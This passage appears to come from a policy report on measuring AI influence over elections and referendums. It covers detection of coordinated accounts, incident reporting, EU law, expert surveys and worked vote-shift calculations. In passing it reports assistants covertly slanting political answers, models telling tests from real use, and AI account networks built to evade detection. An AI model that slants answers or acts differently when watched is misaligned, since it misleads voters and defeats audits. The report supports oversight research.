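Privacy protections make mistakes in log analysis harder to find. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the conversations to check. Anthropic withheld one full set of answers from the Oxford team because it suspected this had happened. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that Claude's descriptions tend to exaggerate problems, so a correct answer without caveats may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore recommends against using these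 groups to measure how common a harm is, and suggests sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

The pilot also excluded business accounts and products that other companies build on Claude, so it would have missed many of the officials whose use matters most. Each study drew a new sample, so researchers couldn't follow the same people over time or learn how they voted. The most serious weakness is that the company under investigation holds the data and runs the analysis. Anthropic's agreements let the teams publish unfavourable findings, but a company that was deliberately slanting its answers probably wouldn't offer such terms.

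### Finding coordinated accounts

Investigators look for fake accounts by searching for accounts that behave too similarly for it to be coincidence. They need the accounts' posts, the times of those posts, and the links they share. Suppose two unconnected people each share 20 articles, picked at random from the 1,000 news articles circulating in a week. On average they will have 0.4 articles in common. The chance that they share ten or more of the same articles is far below one in a billion, so two accounts with that much overlap are probably connected.

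That connection may be innocent. Members of the roofers' union might all share articles from its newsletter, and *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* warns that real grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts. A detector that is usually right can still flag many real accounts. If 1% of a million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of real accounts, it will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones.

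AI makes the method less reliable, because each account can have its own vocabulary, picture and schedule. Operators could even train their accounts to imitate a genuine campaign. The same article recommends testing detectors on simulated networks of AI accounts, but says detection will mostly make manipulation more expensive rather than prevent it. Finding a network, such as the one Russia ran on Twitter in 2016, also doesn't show whether it persuaded anyone.

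### Reports of incidents

Incident reports come from users, journalists, company staff and the companies themselves. Users reported Grok's remarks about South Africa because they could easily see that something was wrong. OpenAI's reports on covert operations are another example. Employees' reports can also contain the strongest evidence of intent, because an employee may have seen the instruction or the message that ordered it.

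But reports, like published cases of covert operations, include only what people notice. Few users would have spotted the six days on which Claude Sonnet 5 gave different scores. The number of reports can also rise simply because people have read in a newspaper what to look for, so a count of incidents is a poor measure of whether manipulation is increasing.

If two groups look for incidents independently, investigators can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose users report 30 cases, auditors find 20, and 6 cases are on both lists. The auditors found 6 of the users' 30 cases, or a fifth. If the auditors' 20 cases are also a fifth of all cases, the total is about 100, and about 56 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to find the same obvious cases, which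 is likely here.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* proposes that the observatory be a network of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies that would collect such evidence in a standard form. An impartial international body would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports that national regulators could act on. Platforms would also have to disclose promptly when they flagged accounts as coordinated, and give real people a way to challenge the decision.

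### Who watches the watchers

A government that monitored citizens' conversations with AI to protect them from manipulation would learn who was undecided, what frightened people and which arguments worked, and it could use that knowledge to manipulate them itself. People might also stop asking about sensitive subjects if they thought officials were listening. A government that had just lost the pension referendum could cite its monitoring system to declare the "no" campaign a foreign operation.

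This objection is decisive against giving a state access to individual conversations, but much weaker against methods that don't need them. An audit uses the investigators' own questions, and members of a panel agree to take part and can leave. A country could therefore learn a lot about its assistants without collecting data from anyone who hasn't agreed.

Log analysis is harder to defend, though in its pilot Anthropic kept the conversations on its own servers and used a tool that dropped any group with too few users. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the results, and they could not. But those results covered a small number of studies, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the risks if it followed users over time.

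Group statistics can also be dangerous without identifying anyone. Anthropic doesn't count learning about large groups of anonymous users as a breach of privacy, because such findings are the purpose of the research. But a government trying to win a referendum could exploit the finding that manual workers in their sixties mostly ask whether the fund will run out. A law could reduce this risk by limiting official studies to what assistants answer, with no breakdown of what different groups of citizens ask or believe.

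Who runs the detection system matters as much as what it collects. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* warns that politicians could use badly designed rules to punish particular platforms, and notes that domestic political elites are often among the main sources of misleading information. The network it proposes would spread the work among many organisations so that no government controlled the evidence. A country could also give the opposition a say in who conducts the audits, and require the auditors to publish their methods before a campaign and their results on a fixed date, whichever side the results help.

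## How a whole country could assess the risk

An audit can show that an assistant leans towards "yes", and a panel survey can show that its users' opinions have shifted. A government preparing for a referendum needs a broader estimate of how likely AI influence is to change the result, and how much harm that would do. Existing laws and company policies don't provide this estimate because they are designed to assess individual models or online services, not a whole country.

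### What European law judges

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also classes systems built to influence how people vote as high-risk, although the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Both rules depend on a system's methods or purpose, so a general-purpose assistant that gives slightly more space to arguments for a higher pension age would probably fall under neither.

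Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the Commission calls a voluntary tool, describes how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to about 5–15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

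Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the code, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. Developers estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world, and should consider wider risks, including harm to democratic processes.

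A developer could do all this carefully and still miss a national problem, because the same model may be one of many in Germany but the only one that works well in a smaller country's language. Testing the model may also miss instructions that an operator adds later, like the one that slanted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion.

Assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, cover services as the public uses them. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that this gave OpenAI four months to meet extra duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. Under the DSA, those risks include harm to public debate and elections.

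ChatGPT is the first chatbot to receive this status. It had 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that 28 services are under these duties and that the newest three have until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to answer many of the open questions only over the following months (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

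This comes closer to what a country needs, because the DSA requires companies to consider regional and linguistic differences. But OpenAI will assess only ChatGPT. If several assistants share a mild slant, each company could accurately report a small risk while the country is exposed to their combined effect. The threshold is also based on users across the whole EU, so an assistant used by all 1.4 million people in Estonia, and by nobody else, would fall far below it.

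### What companies test for

Most AI companies decide for themselves which dangers to test for. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such measures are voluntary.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have treated manipulation differently. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework, which calls for extra safeguards if a model could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, leaving the problem to its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and its investigations of covert operations. Anthropic left persuasion out of its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not yet well enough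 understood, though its usage rules prohibit influence operations.

A capability threshold makes sense for a danger that a single, unusually persuasive model could cause. It would miss a mild slant in an assistant that a fifth of a country consults, since the model behind it may be no more persuasive than its rivals. Usage rules restrain a company's customers but don't stop the company from slanting its own product.

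### Who watches for foreign influence

Several governments have agencies that look for foreign influence. France created Viginum in 2021 to detect foreign interference online, and Sweden set up its Psychological Defence Agency in 2022. Other governments require agents of foreign interests to register. The United States has done so since 1938 and Australia since 2018, and the United Kingdom opened its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme in July 2025.

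None of these governments designed its scheme with AI advice in mind. A register records people and organisations that act for a foreign power or client, so it wouldn't list a chatbot that a pensions ministry consults. If a foreign government ordered an AI company to slant its answers, the company might have to register in Britain, but one that had secretly agreed to do so would be unlikely to register. Viginum can examine public posts, but not a chatbot's private answers to an official. The schemes would also miss a slant that came from a domestic company or that nobody intended, because neither is foreign interference.

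CAISI's tests of Chinese models and the UK AI Security Institute's work with British voters come closer, but neither estimated the effect on a particular national decision.

### A proposed observatory and a pilot index

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* proposes an AI Influence Observatory to bring scattered evidence together. Its members would collect a narrow, privacy-protecting set of data and let approved researchers analyse it in a secure environment. Reports from journalists and whistleblowers would help them check what the technical data appeared to show.

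A country too small to run its own investigations could benefit most from the observatory's verified reports. But the proposal concerns coordinated fake accounts, and the reports would list incidents rather than estimate risk. An AI assistant whose answers were always slightly slanted might never cause an incident to report.

Other researchers have built a pilot index that scores 27 countries on how well they could resist democratic decline made worse by AI. It combines 117 indicators under five headings: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarisation. Denmark scored highest, with 86.2 out of 100, and China lowest, with 28.6. The top ten were all liberal democracies.

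That pattern is less informative than it seems. Only 29 of the 117 indicators concern AI, so the ranking largely reflects how democratic each country already was. The scores also depend on how the researchers combine the headings. They chose a simple average, which lets strengths make up for a weakness. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, penalises a single weak point much more heavily:

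| | Four headings | Fifth heading | Simple average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven country | 90 each | 20 | 76 | 67 |
| Even country | 70 each | 70 | 70 | 70 |

These two countries are invented, but the choice of average also changes the rankings of real ones. New Zealand falls from 10th to 19th under the geometric average because it scores relatively badly on polarisation. The right method depends on whether good courts and newspapers can compensate for a divided public, and the index can't show whether they can.

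The pilot does not yet cover AI inside government, gradual change that nobody intends, or the ways AI could help a democracy. It could help an international body choose which countries to study first, but a government couldn't use it to decide whether a particular referendum was at risk.

### What 272 experts expect

Where measurements are missing, a country can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

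One of the risks was "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", defined as the use of AI to manipulate political processes, public opinion or behaviour through large campaigns, spying or censorship. Experts could name up to three risks that concerned them most, and 22.1% named this one. It came third, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the concentration of power (23.5%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. It led the next two risks by only half a percentage point, or one or two experts.

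Severity was a separate question, answered only by people who said they knew the subject. For influence at scale, 96 did. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gives the wording: experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was by 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including harm to democratic norms:

| Level | Harm to democratic norms |
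|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor violations |
| Minor | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | Systematic voter suppression and weakened institutions |
| Severe | Institutions break down and an authoritarian government takes over |
| Catastrophic | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes permanent |

Experts estimated that if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, every risk would have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but only the five most severe would have more than a 10% chance. Influence at scale was not among those five, so its estimated chance must lie between 5% and 10%.

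A government should be careful with that range. On the scale for democratic norms, a foreign AI campaign that reversed one pension referendum would count as "minor". But experts had to choose the highest level reached by any kind of harm, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. An expert could therefore rate the same referendum as minor or catastrophic, depending on whether they thought about the vote or the pension fund.

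Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Of the experts who reported their region, 79% came from Europe or North America.

The written comments help explain the ratings. One expert argued that programmers, chief executives and ministers are as open to AI influence as ordinary users, because they share the same human biases. Another doubted that false information from AI would add much harm, since people already absorb so much misinformation from ordinary sources. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that disinformation may need international coordination as well as national laws because it crosses borders.

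The study also divides the risk to a country among several categories. Influence at scale covers deliberate campaigns, while accidental falsehoods, the loss of a shared reality and overreliance on AI are separate categories. A government can't add the figures together, because the same event could belong to more than one category.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, draws on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It also splits the subject, discussing influence and manipulation under malicious use and human autonomy under systemic risks. It reviews the evidence but doesn't recommend policies or assess individual countries. One global figure wouldn't be enough, because AI use varies widely between countries. According to the report, over half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10%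 in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### An assessment in seven steps

The procedure in the table is a synthesis of the methods and evidence from the studies already described. No government has tested it.

| Step | What to estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decisions at stake | Which votes, laws and policies AI could affect | Calendars of elections, bills and ministry decisions |
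| 2. Reach | How many people consult AI about each one | Surveys and company logs |
| 3. Provider concentration | How many of them depend on the same model | Surveys and purchasing records |
| 4. Bias | Which way the answers lean, and how far | Repeated audits in national languages |
| 5. Effect per person | How many people the answers move | Experiments with the country's own citizens |
| 6. Closeness | How small a shift would reverse the decision | Polls and counts of parliamentary votes |
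| 7. Strength of correction | Whether anyone would notice an error and undo it | Past cases and exercises |

The first step is to list the decisions to assess, because the other estimates depend on which decisions are chosen. An assistant could be neutral on the pension age and slanted on immigration, and far more people might ask it about one than the other. The list should include decisions that voters don't make, such as which options a ministry puts on the ballot. An independent body should settle the list before a campaign starts, so that a government can't search afterwards for evidence that it was cheated.

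Survey questions about reach should be specific to the decision. "Have you asked an AI assistant about the pension age?" is a better question than "Do you use AI?", because most people who use AI for work or homework will never ask it about pensions. A separate question could cover AI-written summaries in search results, which people may read without thinking of them as AI.

Concentration depends more on underlying models than on brand names. A bank's chatbot, a newspaper's summary tool and a ministry's assistant may all run on the same model. Suppose every model has a slant of the same size, equally likely to favour either side. If four models share the market equally and their slants are independent, the slants partly cancel out, and the typical overall slant is half what it would be with one model. With ten models it is about a third. But if the slants have a correlation of 0.8, using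 four models instead of one reduces the typical overall slant by only about 8%. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar leanings across developers, which suggests that competition may protect a country less than the number of brands implies.

An audit for bias has to cover the finished products, including any instructions their operators have added. Auditors should also make their questions look like ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often tell a test from a real conversation.

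A country should estimate the effect per person from experiments on its own population where possible, because results differed between Britain, India and the United States in Google DeepMind's experiments. A country that can't afford its own experiment could use a range of estimates from elsewhere, and should say so.

Correction is the hardest step to measure. The next parliament can easily reverse a rise in the pension age, but leaving an international union is hard to reverse. A government could also hold exercises, such as leaving a serious option out of a mock briefing to see whether anyone in the ministry, parliament or press notices. For questions it can't test this way, it could run a small Delphi study of its own, with some members chosen by the opposition and some with a good record as forecasters.

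### A worked case with 40 million voters

The middle steps combine by multiplication:

people who change = voters × share reached × slanted provider's share × effect per person

Suppose a country holds a referendum on its pension age, and all of its 40 million voters take part. In one scenario, 20% of them consult an assistant that covertly leans towards "yes". In the other, 1% talk to a chatbot that openly argues for "yes". The effects per person come from the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, and we assume for now that the slanted provider's share is 100%.

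| | Slanted assistant | Open persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 8 million | 400,000 |
| Effect per person (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| People who change | 80,000 | 84,000 |
| Change in margin if they switch from "no" to "yes" | 160,000 votes (0.40 points) | 168,000 votes (0.42 points) |
| Change in margin if they would otherwise have cast a blank vote | 80,000 votes (0.20 points) | 84,000 votes (0.21 points) |

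Each person who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. The slanted assistant could therefore reverse a "no" victory of up to 160,000 votes. Neither scenario would have been enough to reverse the result of the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, where the margin was 3.8 percentage points, or Poland's 2025 presidential run-off, where it was 1.8 points.

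Both effects come from a single policy question, about universal basic income, that researchers put to paid American volunteers, whose answers were not real votes. The two totals are similar, but the one for the covert effect is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the first scenario could mean anything from 128,000 people moving away from "yes" to 296,000 moving towards it. For the open conversation, the interval is about 68,000 to 100,000 people.

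Several of the assumptions also make the totals too high. In the experiment, the assistant always argued against the participant's existing view. If half the people reached already support "yes", there are only half as many to win over, and the totals fall to 40,000 and 42,000. The 84,000 also depends on the open conversations taking place just before polling day. If they took place a month earlier and only 36–42% of the effect remained, as in the *Science* experiments, that total would fall to about 30,000–35,000.

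Reach may be lower too. Surveys have found that roughly 10–15% of British and American voters ask chatbots about politics, and fewer will ask about a single referendum. The campaign chatbot would need to hold 400,000 long conversations to reach 1% of voters. Contacting every voter once would produce only 68,000–136,000 conversations at the response rates that one American campaign achieved by text message.

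The first total could be far too low because it assumes a 1-point effect, which comes from brief remarks in conversations about other things. Slanted answers to people who ask about the pension age could have a larger effect, as the same researchers' social media test suggests. If such answers moved people by 5 points, 400,000 voters would change their minds and the margin could move by 2 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the candidates in Poland. A country that could afford only one new experiment should probably measure the effect of these answers.

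### One provider or several

The estimates so far are based on every assistant that voters consult having the same slant. If only one provider's assistant is slanted, the effect is smaller, in proportion to that provider's market share. The table is still based on 8 million people consulting assistants about the referendum, a 1-point effect, and affected voters switching sides.

| Market | Net number moved to "yes" | Change in margin (votes) |
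|---|---|---|
| All assistants favour "yes" | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| One with 75% of users favours "yes", the rest are neutral | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| One with 25% of users favours "yes", the rest are neutral | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| One with 10% of users favours "yes", the rest are neutral | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| One with 60% favours "yes", one with 40% favours "no" | 16,000 | 32,000 |

In the last row, 80,000 people have still changed their minds because of a slanted assistant, but most of the changes cancel out. A country that looked only at the referendum result could miss these changes. One update could also upset the balance by slanting both assistants in the same direction.

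### From votes to the chance of a different result

Nobody knows the margin before a referendum, but an assessor can estimate the chance that the result will be close enough for AI influence to reverse it. Suppose the "yes" share without AI influence follows a bell curve around the assessor's forecast, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If AI influence switches 80,000 people from "no" to "yes", the "yes" share rises by 0.2 points. This reverses the result only if "yes" would otherwise have received between 49.8% and 50%.

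| Forecast for "yes" without AI influence | Chance of reversal if 80,000 switch | Chance of reversal if 400,000 switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 13% |
| 47% | 1.7% | 9% |
| 44% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

A government can compare these figures with other threats to the referendum and with the cost of prevention, which makes them more useful than a count of votes. A small risk can also grow with repetition. If a country held ten unrelated referendums, each with a 2.7% chance of reversal, the chance of at least one reversal would be about 24%.

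How much a reversal matters then depends on how well the country can correct it. If parliament would review the pension age after two years using good evidence, an unwanted decision might not last long. But if the same assistants also shaped the review, the country might not recognise that the decision was unwanted.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts only the people who talk to an AI, but their friends may pick up the slant from them or argue them out of it. It also leaves out people who miss the vote because an assistant gave them the wrong deadline, and those who stop trusting the result because they believe AI rigged it. The calculation also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Some of the 80,000 may have changed sides because an assistant corrected their mistake about how the pension fund works.

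The failure to detect slow change is a much larger gap. Suppose assistants raise support for later retirement by 0.2 percentage points a year for 15 years. The total is 3 points, but no annual survey of ordinary size would detect a single year's change. The calculation would miss the shift too, because it starts from a forecast based on current opinion, which by the fifteenth year already includes most of the shift. A country could look for such a trend only if it had saved the assistants' answers from the beginning and asked the public the same questions throughout.

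Gradual influence may also narrow the range of reforms that parties propose, and the calculation can't count an option that never reaches a ballot.

Advice to officials needs a separate calculation that counts decisions rather than voters. In the earlier example of a ministry's briefings, a serious option was still missing from 1.25% of decisions when three reviewers checked independently, and from 5% when two of them relied on the same model. If a ministry prepares 200 important briefings a year, a serious option would be missing from an average of 2.5 decisions a year in the first case and 10 in the second.

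The assessor can measure the omissions directly here, without polls or estimates of reach. A small team of outside reviewers can read 200 briefings, provided the ministry gives them access.
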